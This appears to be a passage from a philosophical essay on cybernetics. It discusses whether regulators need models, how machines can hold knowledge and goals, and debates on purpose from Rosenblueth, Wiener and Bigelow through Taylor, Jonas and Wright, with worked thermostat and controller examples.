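The basic filter's variance depends on the noise figures that the designer supplied, not on the readings, and this weakness matters for the question of knowledge. If the sensor had read 30 instead of 21, the estimate would have jumped to 27.6 and the variance would still have fallen to 0.8. Yet with a combined variance of 5, a gap of 12 degrees should almost never occur, and an engineer would suspect a broken sensor. Designers often add a separate check for such surprises, because without one the filter's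 variance can be small even when its estimate is badly wrong.

### Whether a good regulator needs a model

The homeostat stored nothing useful about its surroundings, but Ashby came to think that good regulators must be models. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to move model-making "from optional to compulsory" in engineering. They also hoped to found a theoretical neurology, since a brain that regulates efficiently for survival would have to form models of its environment. If they were right, any good regulator would need something like Turchin's information device.

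Their theorem concerns a regulator whose actions, R, combine with the states of the rest of the system, S, to produce outcomes, Z. (This R is unrelated to Turchin's observing procedure.) They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, which means that the outcomes vary as little as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping h from S to R, so it takes exactly one action for each state in S.

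In a simple example, the weather is either cold or mild, and a house's heating is either on or off. The house is comfortable with the heating on in cold weather or off in mild weather. The other two combinations make it chilly or stuffy. A regulator that heats on exactly the cold days always produces the same outcome, so the entropy of the outcome is zero. Its actions are given by applying the function h to the weather, where h maps "cold" to "on" and "mild" to "off".

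To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes took one action and sometimes another in the same state, with different outcomes. By taking one of them more often, it could make the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal and so lower the entropy, which means it was not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. It can drop all but one of them without loss, which leaves the mapping from states to actions.

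The result is valid, but it concerns a much weaker kind of model than Turchin's. The mapping gives an action for each state of the system but not the next state. It contains nothing like Mₐ, so a regulator can be a model of the weather in this sense without predicting it. A regulator can even be a model while always doing the same thing, if one action produces the same outcome in every state. Conant and Ashby point out that a regulator can be just as successful without being a model, but only if it is more complicated than necessary. Because entropy measures only variation, a heating system that always kept the house at 35 degrees would be as successful by this measure as one that kept it at 20.

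Wentworth (2021) added in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof lets the regulator observe the system's state perfectly, so a device that copied the state to its output would count as a model of it. He instead considered a regulator that receives incomplete data and chooses the action with the highest expected utility (the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). The simplest such regulator behaves exactly like one that works out a probability for each state and then decides from those probabilities alone, but it need not work them out. A table listing an action for every possible reading would produce the same behaviour.

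Wentworth then found conditions under which a regulator must store the probabilities. For example, a gardener might read some instruments in the evening and later learn what it would cost to protect the plants from frost. If frost would destroy plants worth 100 and protection always costs 50, the gardener only needs to remember whether the chance of frost is above one half. If protection could cost any amount, the gardener must remember the probability itself, because much smaller differences can change the decision. At a cost of 35, protection is worth buying when the chance of frost is 40 per cent but not when it is 30. Wentworth proved more generally that if an agent must decide as well as possible, keep as little information as possible and be ready for a wide enough range of later decisions, then what it keeps is equivalent to a belief state.

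This result supports Turchin better than the original theorem does. It gives a reason for an information device to store facts about the world instead of ready-made responses, especially in agents that have many possible tasks, as people do and thermostats don't. However, the proof assumes ideal decisions and the smallest possible memory, and no animal or machine fully meets either condition.

Control engineers arrived at a different requirement, the internal model principle, through work in the mid-1970s, according to *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2021). The principle applies when a controller has to bring its error to zero even though its designer does not know the exact properties of the thing it controls. The controller must then use feedback from the quantity it regulates, and the feedback path must contain a copy of the process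 that generates the disturbance.

A house in steady cold weather shows why. If it is 0 degrees outside and the house loses 0.1 kilowatts for every degree it is warmer than the outside air, holding it at 20 degrees takes 2 kilowatts. A controller set to 20 that supplies 1 kilowatt for each degree below the set point supplies nothing at 20, so the house cannot stay there. It settles at about 18.2 degrees, where the heat supplied equals the heat lost. A controller that responds ten times as strongly gets the house to about 19.8 degrees, still short of 20, and stronger responses bring a greater risk of oscillation. Watt's governor fails to hold its set speed exactly for the same reason.

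The usual remedy is an integrator, a component that adds up the error over time. While the house is below 20 degrees, the stored total grows and so does the heat. Once the error is zero, the total stops changing and holds the heating at exactly 2 kilowatts. Without an error, the integrator's value stays constant, as does the disturbance it has to cancel. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls once a day, the controller would need a component that can itself produce a daily rise and fall.

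Unlike Conant and Ashby's mapping, models of this kind change over time as their targets do. But they are very narrow. The same integrator compensates for cold weather and for a broken window, and nothing in it distinguishes the two.

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind one general version of the principle, including that a controller stops responding to what it controls once it has reached its goal. Mark Twain, whom Bin and colleagues quote, learned from a Mississippi pilot to steer by the shape of the river in his head and ignore the shape before his eyes. A controller that meets this assumption works in much the same way. Many controllers do not meet it. For example, a thermostat has to keep reacting if random disturbances keep moving the room's temperature within a permitted range.

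With this assumption, Baltieri and colleagues prove that the controller models the whole system, including itself. To reach the usual conclusion, that it models the environment, they must also assume that each state of the environment occurs with only one state of the whole system. They find this second assumption hard to justify in practice.

For a system that receives no inputs, their definition of a model is Turchin's equation without the choice of action. They then use it in reverse, taking all the states of the world that a given state of the model might correspond to and treating them as a belief about the world. As the model runs, these beliefs change as Bayesian reasoning requires, in a version that tracks which states are possible instead of how probable they are. But the observations don't affect the beliefs. A well-made clock similarly stays in time with the sun without detecting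 it. A Kalman filter is closer to what people call finding out, because a reading changes its estimate.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) changed the definition of having a model so that every good regulator counts as having one. An observer decides which combinations of agent and environment states count as good. The agent is a good regulator if some of these good combinations form a set that the agent and environment never leave once in it. For each internal state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states that occur with it in this set and treats the list as the agent's belief.

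A two-state thermostat is enough to test this. The room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches the heating off at 21 degrees and on at 19, and leaves it unchanged at 20. If the room starts at 19 with the heating on, its temperature goes to 20, 21, 20 and 19, then repeats the cycle. "On" therefore occurs with 19 and 20, and "off" with 20 and 21.

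| Thermostat's state | Belief attributed to it | Next reading | New state | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 or 20 | 20 | On | 19 or 20 |
| On | 19 or 20 | 21 | Off | 20 or 21 |
| Off | 20 or 21 | 20 | Off | 20 or 21 |
| Off | 20 or 21 | 19 | On | 19 or 20 |

The new belief always includes the true temperature, but it is vaguer than it could be. A reading of 20 would justify certainty about the temperature, but the thermostat has only one switch to store that information. Virgo and colleagues allow a believer to forget in this way, but not to hold a belief that excludes something the evidence has left open.

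Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator has such beliefs, and that anything with such beliefs is a good regulator if it also "believes" it is meeting its goal. The result applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state, so its belief that the door is somewhere acceptable never changes. They call this model trivial and contrast it with the model one would attribute to a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They reject Conant and Ashby's view that designers should always begin by making a model. They stress that the observer chooses where the agent ends and what counts as success, and that another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same device.

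The theorem therefore cannot show that an intellect needs an information device with parts of its own. Watt's governor and Walter's tortoises would pass the test whenever they succeed at a task. A thermostat differs from a detective in how much its internal state varies with the facts and how much of its success depends on that variation. Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a measure of this.

### Prediction as the criterion of truth

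Much of what people know does not directly predict anything they could observe. Turchin therefore defined a piece of knowledge recursively, as an object that we can use to produce predictions or other pieces of knowledge. For example, the equation x + y = y + x is too abstract to check against the world, but we can use it to produce 7 + 4 = 4 + 7, which produces the prediction that seven apples and four apples make eleven in either order. The chain can be any length. Turchin calls an object empty if it produces other objects forever without reaching a prediction. We cannot always tell in advance whether an object is empty, so he excludes it from knowledge only when someone has proved that it is.

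He also makes the stronger claim that the only criterion of truth is the predictive power that knowledge gives. He calls true knowledge an instrument of survival. Because two bodies of knowledge may be good at predicting different things, he concludes that there is no universal and absolute criterion of truth.

Philosophers have usually distinguished truth from usefulness. According to an analysis that goes back to Plato's *Theaetetus*, a person knows something if they believe it, it is true and they have good justification for believing it. A sentence can be true on this account even if nobody can use it to predict anything. Julius Caesar either ate breakfast on the day he crossed the Rubicon or did not, though no trace may remain to show which. False theories can also predict well. Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at the centre and still predicted well where the planets would appear.

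Turchin's best defence is that a criterion is a way to tell whether something is true, not an account of what truth is. We gave up Ptolemy's astronomy because theories with greater predictive power replaced it, and a historian who claims to know about Caesar's breakfast has to expect some document or remains to turn up. But the Principia Cybernetica Web's manifesto goes further, saying that truth must be "defined from this perspective". That definition is circular, because to find out whether a theory predicts well we have to compare its predictions with what happened, so it must already be true or false that, for example, a thermometer read 20. Bertrand Russell made a similar objection to William James, who had tied truth to what is useful to believe.

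Survival is a poor guide even to predictive power. A deer that runs at every rustle, as if each were a wolf, may be wrong 99 times out of 100 and still outlive a deer that waits to be sure. The nervous deer makes better decisions despite its worse predictions, because a needless run does much less harm than a missed wolf. In a two-part agent, the information device should report the real chance of a wolf, and the decision maker should weigh that chance against the harm each mistake would do. So Turchin's own division of the agent is a reason for him not to judge knowledge by survival.

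Turchin's definition does better with a difficulty for the traditional analysis. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. Russell had earlier described someone who gets the time right by looking at a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be correct. Similarly, someone who reads a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees in a room that happens to be at 20 has a true belief and a decent reason for holding it. But Turchin's definition concerns a generator of predictions, which has to work on more than one occasion. When the heater runs, the model predicts 22, the thermometer still reads 20, and the model fails.

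Justification is harder to find in a machine. A Kalman filter's estimate of 20.4 degrees is almost certainly not exactly right, but the filter also calculates a variance, which implies about a 95 per cent chance that the room is between 18.6 and 22.2 degrees. If the designer's noise figures are right, ranges calculated in this way will contain the true temperature about 19 times in 20. Some philosophers, notably Alvin Goldman, hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not the believer can explain why the process is reliable. The filter does well by that standard. Others think a knower must have access to reasons. The engineer who tested the sensor has reasons to trust the filter, but the filter has no access to them, and its variance stays the same when the sensor breaks.

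### Information that cannot be false

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain knowledge in terms that could apply to instruments and animals as well as people. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he held that a signal carries the information that something is true only if, given the signal, the probability that it is true is 1. On his account, to know something is to have a belief caused or sustained by the information that it is true. If a doorbell rings only when someone presses the button, its ringing carries the information that someone is at the door. A person who believes that someone is there because they heard the bell therefore knows it.

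Dretske insisted on certainty because, if a message carries information about an event, a faithful copy of the message should carry it too. With any lower threshold, this fails over a long enough chain of copies. If each of two links is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that both are right is 81 per cent.

A Kalman filter does not meet this condition, because its belief state gives a probability below 1 to any range of temperatures that leaves out some possible ones. Dretske could reply that we hold certain background conditions fixed when we calculate the probabilities, so a gauge in good order can carry information even though gauges sometimes break. This reply works for a cut wire but not for the ordinary noise that the filter was built to handle, because the filter's calculations treat that noise as a live source of error. On Dretske's account,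 then, one of the best information devices engineers have lacks knowledge, and so do most people whenever they rely on imperfect evidence. That looks to me more like a fault in the condition than in the filter.

A deeper problem is that beliefs are often wrong, whereas a state that merely carries information can never be wrong if information is always true. Dretske answered in 1981 that a state acquires its content during a period of learning. For example, a child learns to apply the word "robin" when only robins produce a certain internal state. Afterwards, a different bird can produce the same state and so cause a false belief. Critics such as Jerry Fodor replied that nothing marks the end of the learning period. If another bird would have set off the state during the lessons, the state only ever indicated "a robin or something that looks like one", and the later belief was not false.

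Dretske later relied on function, as Millikan did. On this view, a fuel gauge can be wrong because its job is to indicate fuel. An artificial device usually gets its job from its makers and users. The filter's estimate is about the temperature of this room, not the voltage in the wire, because engineers built the filter to estimate temperature. The device therefore has a standard of correctness, but other people set it. An animal's sensory states may get their functions from natural selection or from the animal's own learning, and a machine that learns from its mistakes could arguably acquire functions in a similar way.

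Kenneth Sayre's *Cybernetics and the Philosophy of Mind* (1976) is closer to Turchin's approach. Sayre adopted the mathematical theory of communication, which defines information as a reduction of uncertainty, and considered information more basic than mind or matter. He explained perception and learning as ways organisms use information to adapt to their surroundings. This approach works even when readings are noisy. When the Kalman filter's variance falls from 4 to 0.8, the reading has supplied ½ log₂(4/0.8), or about 1.16 bits, of information about the temperature.

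But the calculation gives 1.16 bits whether the sensor read 21 or, because of a fault, 30. The amount of information does not determine what a state is about or whether it is correct. Sayre's emphasis on use supplies part of what is missing. A tree's rings carry information about past summers, but the tree does not use it to guide itself, as a controller uses the filter's estimate to set the heating. Use alone cannot distinguish knowledge from a helpful mistake, as the nervous deer shows.

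### McCarthy's thermostat and Searle's objection

Dretske's account and the traditional analysis both require belief for knowledge, so whether machines know things depends partly on whether they believe anything. John McCarthy thought that even a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold or too hot, and that it acts accordingly. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

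McCarthy accepted that nobody needs to ascribe these beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, because its physical workings are simple to explain. He chose the thermostat because its simplicity makes it clearer what ascribing a belief involves. The practical case for ascribing beliefs is stronger with a complicated program. Someone who knows what Shakey had recorded about a door, but not the condition of each circuit in its computer, can express that knowledge briefly and accurately by saying "it believes the door is open."

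John Searle replied in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a theory of mind has to begin from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory that denies this difference is false. He argued that real beliefs can be true or false, strong or weak, and rational or superstitious, and he did not think a thermostat was even a candidate for having them. He also described a man who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for matching Chinese symbols so well that people outside the room take him for a Chinese speaker. Because the man still understands none of the symbols, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

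McCarthy answered that Searle had confused the man with the process he carries out. If the man memorised all the rules, he would still not understand Chinese, but the process running in his head might, much as two personalities can share one body. Searle found it absurd that a second mind could arise just because someone follows rules. They disagreed about whether the right organisation is sufficient for understanding, so describing the room in more detail could not settle the dispute.

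The Kalman filter blurs part of Searle's contrast. Its estimate can be right or wrong, and its variance represents the degree of confidence in that estimate. If it includes a check for surprising readings, it can also stop relying on a sensor. A defender of McCarthy can say that belief comes in degrees and that a thermostat has very little of it. Scientists have rejected firmly held assumptions before, including the assumption that whales are fish.

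Searle's best reply is that a device gets these features from the people who interpret it. The number 20.4 in a computer's memory is a pattern of voltages, and people decide that it stands for degrees in a room. A person who feels cold needs no observer to make that feeling about the cold. A theorem by Virgo and colleagues makes his worry more precise. If every successful regulator, including a doorstop, has beliefs under some interpretation, then the existence of such an interpretation cannot distinguish believers from everything else.

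McCarthy's test of usefulness rules out some attributions of belief, since attributing beliefs to a doorstop doesn't help anyone understand it. Virgo and colleagues also point out that although an observer chooses the interpretation, the patterns that make it possible are real properties of the system. For example, if a room stays between 19 and 21 degrees, the "on" state of the two-state thermostat can be interpreted as a belief that the temperature is 19 or 20, but not as a belief that it is only 21, because the actual temperature would soon contradict that. There are therefore facts about which states of a device track which states of the world, but whether this is enough for understanding remains open.

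Turchin can identify the information device with our knowledge only if there is a sense of "knowledge" that a machine can satisfy and that people recognise in themselves. A thermostat's sensor does not qualify even by his own definition, because a reading of 18 cannot be used to predict anything until it is combined with a rule about what heating does. A Kalman filter does qualify, because it holds reliable, correctable information about a particular thing and uses it to predict the results of actions. This is roughly what drivers mean when they say that the navigation system knows where the car is. People have this kind of knowledge too, and even Dawson's patient with the slots would count as knowing the slots' angles in this sense. But people also know things in a sense that involves understanding a claim and being able to give reasons for it.

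## Stored goals and whether they give a machine purposes

A navigation system can estimate a car's position accurately but cannot suggest a route until someone enters a destination. To keep a goal, as Turchin's decision maker does, a machine needs something inside it that stays the same while its readings change and determines how it responds to them. Engineers usually provide a fixed set point, a set point that another controller adjusts, or a cost function (a formula that scores outcomes and actions). Cyberneticians and philosophers have argued since 1943 about whether any of these gives the machine a purpose.

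### How a machine holds a goal

Gary Cziko, in *The Things We Do* (2000), introduces feedback control with a flush toilet. The Greek inventor Ktesibios used a similar device to keep a water clock accurate by holding its water level constant, since water flows faster from a full container than from a nearly empty one. In a toilet tank, a float rises with the water and shuts the inlet valve at a certain height. The goal is just the shape of the arm that joins the float to the valve. A plumber can change the water level by bending the arm, but the tank cannot bend it itself.

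An animal's set points can change. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* (1948), credited the physiologist Walter Cannon with noticing that demands on a system may alter the value it returns to. During a fever, for example, the body may regulate its temperature at 39 degrees instead of 37, so a patient at 38 shivers and asks for blankets. Chemical signals from the immune response change the set point from outside the loop that produces the shivering.

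The control theorist William Powers built a theory of human behaviour on control systems that set the goals of other control systems. *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989) collects his papers on the theory, beginning with *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior*, which he published with two colleagues in 1960. In this theory, each control system compares a perception with a reference signal, his term for a set point, and acts to reduce the difference. The lowest systems do this by tensing muscles, and all the others by adjusting the reference signals of the systems below them.

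A car's cruise control can be extended in the same way. The ordinary kind holds whatever speed the driver has chosen. Suppose that a higher loop now chooses the speed so as to stay 60 metres behind the car in front, using the rule

set speed = speed of the car in front + 0.1 × (gap − 60).

If the car in front is travelling at 25 metres per second and the gap is only 40 metres, the higher loop sets a speed of 23 metres per second. The lower loop adjusts the throttle to hold that speed uphill or downhill. As the gap widens to 50 metres, the set speed rises to 24, and at 60 metres it reaches 25. The lower loop receives no information about the gap and cannot change the speed it has to hold. The higher loop constantly changes that speed, but it cannot change its own target, a gap of 60 metres.

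A cost function stores a goal less directly. Take the house from the discussion of integrators, which loses 0.1 kilowatts for every degree it is warmer than the outside air. Let T be its temperature and u the heating in kilowatts, and let the controller choose the steady temperature with the lowest value of

cost = (20 − T)² + 25u².

The 25 makes one kilowatt of heating count for as much as being five degrees too cold. When it is 0 degrees outside, keeping the house at 20 takes 2 kilowatts and gives a total of 100. Keeping it at 16 takes 1.6 kilowatts and gives 16 + 64 = 80, the lowest possible total. When it is 10 degrees outside, the best temperature is 18. The controller therefore aims at 16 on one day and 18 on another, although neither number appears in the formula, and in cold weather it never chooses the 20 that does.

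The designer chooses the weights in a cost function, often by trying several values and watching what the machine does. A program could in principle overwrite its own weights. But if it used its current formula to evaluate reducing the weight on heating to zero, it would reject the change, because it would then keep the house at 20, which the current formula scores as worse (100 instead of 80). A goal of this sort can therefore be physically easy to change even though changing it scores worse by the machine's current formula.

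### Where the highest goal comes from

In *The Things We Do*, Cziko complains that early work on feedback left it unclear how a system represents its purpose and where the purpose comes from. Powers's hierarchy explains each goal by the goal above it. The cruise control holds 23 metres per second to restore the gap, and an engineer specified the gap to prevent collisions. In a person, according to Powers, the levels continue upwards through sequences of actions and general principles to what he called system concepts, such as a person's idea of who they are. Someone might keep a safe distance on the road because they have a principle against endangering others, and hold to the principle because they want to be a considerate person. This raises the question of what sets that goal.

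Glanville (1995) argues in *A Ship without a Rudder* that every goal must have a goal of its own, so there is always another level. He also holds that whether something is a goal depends on an observer, which makes the regress less of a problem, because it goes only as far as somebody chooses to take it. Powers thought the regress ended inside the organism. He proposed a separate reorganising system that monitors intrinsic quantities, such as nutrients in the blood. These quantities resemble Ashby's essential variables, and an animal inherits the values at which they should stay. When they drift from those values, the reorganising system makes random changes to the hierarchy of control until the drift stops. Powers took this idea largely from Ashby's homeostat.

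On Powers's account, trial and error shapes the higher goals, and animals inherit the standard for judging the trials because ancestors whose bodies maintained it left more offspring. Natural selection had no goal in producing that standard. Glanville's rule seems right for goals that are means to something else, but a goal at the top needs only a cause.

A set of goals may also have no highest goal. In 1945 McCulloch described a nerve circuit that would make an animal choose the first of three things over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. The animal would always have something to do, but it would have no highest value.

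Neither the cruise control nor the human body chose its own goal. An engineer chose the cruise control's 60 metres, and nobody chose the blood sugar level that the body maintains. If having a purpose required choosing one's highest goal, it would be hard to see how people could have purposes either. The cyberneticians who first tried to define purpose looked at behaviour and did not require that choice.

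### The 1943 definition

According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the definition grew out of war work. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device that would use tracking data to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. They and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth then wrote a short paper about purpose in general.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed studying any object by its outputs and how they relate to its inputs, without considering how it works inside. They defined behaviour as any change in an entity relative to its surroundings, and called it active when the object itself supplies the energy. They called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation,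 in time or space, with another object or event.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behavior purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. They admitted that this phrase is vague, but thought people understood purpose well from their own voluntary acts. As in Wiener's cigarette example, we choose the aim and not the muscle movements. They suggested that this was why physiologists had made so little progress in explaining voluntary movement, since an experimenter who stimulates the motor areas of the brain triggers an output but not a purpose. Ernst von Glasersfeld, in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), gives the example of a rat that finds its maze flooded and swims to the food. The rat changes its movements but keeps its goal.

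Not every machine is purposeful on this definition. A roulette wheel is meant to produce random results. A clock moves in an orderly way, but its movement isn't directed towards a final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random, so reaching a target is not intrinsic to how it works. Rosenblueth and colleagues do consider a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful. Their classification applies to both animals and machines.

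| Class of behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Passive | A thrown object, or a bird soaring |
| Purposeful, with no feedback during the act | A frog striking at a fly |
| Purposeful, with feedback but no prediction | An amoeba following a source |
| Purposeful, with feedback and prediction | A cat running towards the place where a mouse will be |

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Scientists distrusted teleology because it seemed to require a cause that came after its effect, as if the sinking of a ship drew the torpedo through the water. Feedback requires no such cause, because signals from the ship reach the torpedo before each correction, and the whole process can be deterministic.

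Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but they also describe a class of purposeful behaviour without it. They reconcile the two by requiring signals from the goal at some time, though not necessarily during the act. A frog, for example, sees the fly before it strikes, but the strike is too fast for vision to correct. If the fly leaves at the last moment, the frog strikes at nothing. Its behaviour is still directed at a fly, but only something inside the frog can be directing it, and the behaviourist method excluded the inside of the animal from study.

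### Taylor's objections and the reply

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked nearly every step of this argument. He observed that a static object would count as "behaving" if things moved around it, since it would change relative to its surroundings. He also noticed that the cyberneticians used the word "correlation" only once and never defined it. He took it to mean that two things stand in some mutual relationship, which is a weak restriction.

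A clockwork toy car illustrates his complaint that the definition covers too much. The car runs across the floor under its own power and comes to rest against a chair leg, so it has reached a final condition and a definite spatial relation to another object. To exclude the toy, one has to say that its movement was not *directed* at the chair, which is true but uses the idea of purpose to define purpose.

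The broad definition lets in accidents like the toy's. The narrower class of teleological behaviour excludes the toy because it requires feedback, and nothing corrected the toy's course. But this class does worse with Taylor's other main objection, that people pursue things that do not exist. Alchemists spent centuries looking for a substance that would turn lead into gold. They could never reach a correlation with it, and they received no signals from it by which to measure their remaining error, so the feedback requirement excludes their search even though it had a purpose.

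*Philosophy of Science* printed Taylor's critique, a reply and his rejoinder together in October 1950. In the reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener began by remarking that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. They argued that purpose is useful in science only if observers can recognise it from an act, without speculating about the nature of whatever performs it. Whatever counts as evidence of purpose in an animal should then also count in a machine. They also complained that Taylor had not explained what he meant by purpose.

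Taylor accepted this last complaint and proposed that behaviour is purposive when the agent desires some outcome, believes that the behaviour will help to bring it about, and behaves that way as a result. The belief need not be conscious. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. Taylor added that an agent does not have to watch its own behaviour to find out what its purpose is, so the evidence available to an outside observer must be incomplete.

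Taylor credited the account to Ducasse's *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* (1926). Ducasse agreed with Edwin Guthrie that explanations by purpose were more respectable than scientists thought, but found Guthrie's way of distinguishing them from mechanical explanations too loose. Taylor thought the cyberneticians' thesis was not new either. Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917) had reviewed a nearly identical one, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among the examples. Perry himself preferred to say that an action is purposeful when it occurs because it agrees with what the agent expects.

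Taylor's account handles the alchemists well, since one can desire and believe in something that does not exist. Taylor objected to feedback without belief and desire, and Turchin's two parts are supposed to provide something close to both. A machine with a world model and a separate goal might therefore satisfy him, if he agreed that its model contains beliefs and that its stored goal is a desire. McCarthy would readily grant the beliefs. It is harder to show that the stored goal is a desire, because it is not obvious that anything in a machine amounts to wanting.

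### The cat at the empty mousehole

Israel Scheffler pressed the problem of the missing goal object in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) and added a problem about multiple goals. A cat waiting at a mousehole illustrates both problems. Suppose the mouse moved out yesterday. The cat still crouches, watches the hole and tenses at every faint sound. Anyone would say it is waiting for a mouse, but no mouse is sending it signals, and it will not reach a correlation with one.

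Choosing a goal that does exist, such as the hole, doesn't solve the problem, because the cat is already there. If the error were its distance from the hole, the error would be zero and the cat would have nothing to correct. A better solution is to say that the cat is waiting for a mouse because, if one came out, the cat would adjust its movements until it caught the mouse. The philosopher Ernest Nagel relied on conditionals of this kind in his account of goal-directed systems, which he thought could be described in purely mechanical terms. Matthew Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), traces Nagel's account back to cybernetics and thinks that the objections of Scheffler and later critics raise serious problems for it.

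The conditional runs into the problem of multiple goals. If a mouse came out and the cat caught it, the cat would have a fuller stomach, the house would have one mouse fewer and the owner would be pleased. Most of us think that the cat wants the mouse and has no interest in the owner's pest problem, but the cat's adjustments would lead to all of these outcomes equally well, through the same pattern of feedback. Defining the goal as whatever the behaviour would bring about if it succeeded does not help, because all of these results would follow.

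A stored goal deals with the problem of the missing object. If someone had secretly removed the box that Shakey was to fetch, the sentence stating its task would still have been in the computer, and Shakey would still have planned its route and set off. The goal would have existed without its object, as the word "unicorn" does. Storing the goal also makes multiple goals less of a problem. Pushing the box also pushes some dust across the floor, but the sentence mentions the box, not the dust.

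Rosenblueth and colleagues could not use this solution without giving up their method, because it depends on what is inside the machine. It also shifts the difficulty to explaining what makes the sentence refer to a box. The earlier arguments about Dretske, Millikan and Searle apply here just as they do to an estimate of temperature. Shakey's symbol refers to the box because its programmers used it that way, but the cat has no programmers, so its case needs a different explanation.

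### Jonas on carrying out a purpose and having one

In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that the cyberneticians confused carrying out a purpose with having one. A target-seeking torpedo carries out the navy's purpose of sinking a ship. It is more sophisticated than a gun because it can correct its course, but it makes no difference to the torpedo whether it hits or misses.

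Jonas contrasted servomechanisms with animals. Cyberneticians described an animal as receptors and effectors with a controller between them, but he thought they had left out the need that makes an animal use these parts. An organism has to keep taking in and transforming matter to exist, while a servomechanism exists whether it is running or switched off. Because an organism can fail, it is concerned with how things turn out, and this concern shows as appetite and fear.

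If he was right, this is a problem for Turchin's claim that there is nothing beyond knowledge and will, at least for machines. They would contain information and goals and still lack the concern that makes a goal matter to someone. A defender of the two-part model could not capture that concern by putting very large numbers in the decision maker's cost function. Multiplying the whole cost function for the house by a million would change none of the controller's choices, and the controller would still aim at 16 degrees on a freezing day. The numbers only determine how much one thing counts against another, so they don't settle whether any of it matters to the machine.

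More recent biologists and philosophers hold similar views to Jonas on this point. Hill and colleagues (2025) try to characterise goal-directed activity starting from survival goals, such as supplying the body's tissues with enough nutrition. They emphasise both action and normativity, the difference between things going well and going badly.

Jonas's contrast between organisms and machines is less sharp than it looks, though. Walter's tortoises stopped moving if they failed to reach the hutch where they could recharge, so in a limited sense they had to act to keep going. Jonas could answer that a flat battery does a tortoise no harm, because anybody can charge it later. But a tardigrade, a tiny animal that lives in moss, can dry out until its metabolism almost stops, and revive when it gets wet. While dry, it too exists without keeping itself going. Jonas could reply that the tardigrade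 is built to resume an active life, but a switched-off machine is also built to resume its activity, so he would need another reason to treat them differently.

Need also explains some purposes much better than others. A hunger striker's purpose directly conflicts with survival, and someone finishing a crossword risks nothing by stopping. Jonas can reply that only a creature with needs could have come to care about politics or crosswords. That may be true, but it is a claim about how purposes arise, and it does not rule out that a different history could produce them.

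### Replies from stored goals and from selection

One answer to Jonas is that a machine has a purpose if an internal representation of the goal guides what it does, whoever put the representation there. Andrew Woodfield argued in 1976 that explanations in terms of goals apply first to agents with desires, and extend to other systems to the extent that they have internal states that play a similar part. By this test the torpedo is a better candidate for having a purpose than the gun, because it contains something that determines which way it turns, while the gun contains nothing that corresponds to a target.

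But a simple acoustic torpedo stores at most the goal of having the noise straight ahead, not the goal of sinking ships. It compares the sound on its left with the sound on its right and steers to make them equal. In the Second World War, Allied ships towed noisemakers to attract German acoustic torpedoes. A torpedo that hit a noisemaker did what its mechanism was set to do, but the navy that fired it failed to sink a ship. This difference counts in favour of the reply, since it shows that the torpedo's goal is not just a description of what its owners want. However, the goal is extremely thin, and Jonas would ask how equal loudness could matter to a torpedo.

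Another answer appeals to a history of selection. Larry Wright, in *Teleological Explanations* (1976), proposed that an animal does something for the sake of a goal if the behaviour tends to produce that result and occurs because of that tendency. Cats crouch at mouseholes because crouching has caught mice, for their ancestors and often for the cats themselves. This explains what a cat is waiting for even when the hole is empty. It also explains why the goal is to catch and eat a mouse rather than to please the owner, since pleasing owners played no part in the history of wild cats. The same history determines what the cat's inner states are about, without a programmer having to specify it.

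The history has to be long enough that a sudden change doesn't alter the goal. If every mouse died tonight, cats would still be waiting for mice tomorrow. *Teleology* describes a similar problem for Christopher Boorse's account, which explains the normal function of an organ by what organs of that type usually contribute to the organism's goals. If a pandemic stopped most hearts, the stopped hearts would still be defective, although stopping had become typical. Boorse therefore counts what hearts have done over an extended past, apparently between two lifetimes and a thousand years. Tugby leaves readers to judge how much this imprecision matters.

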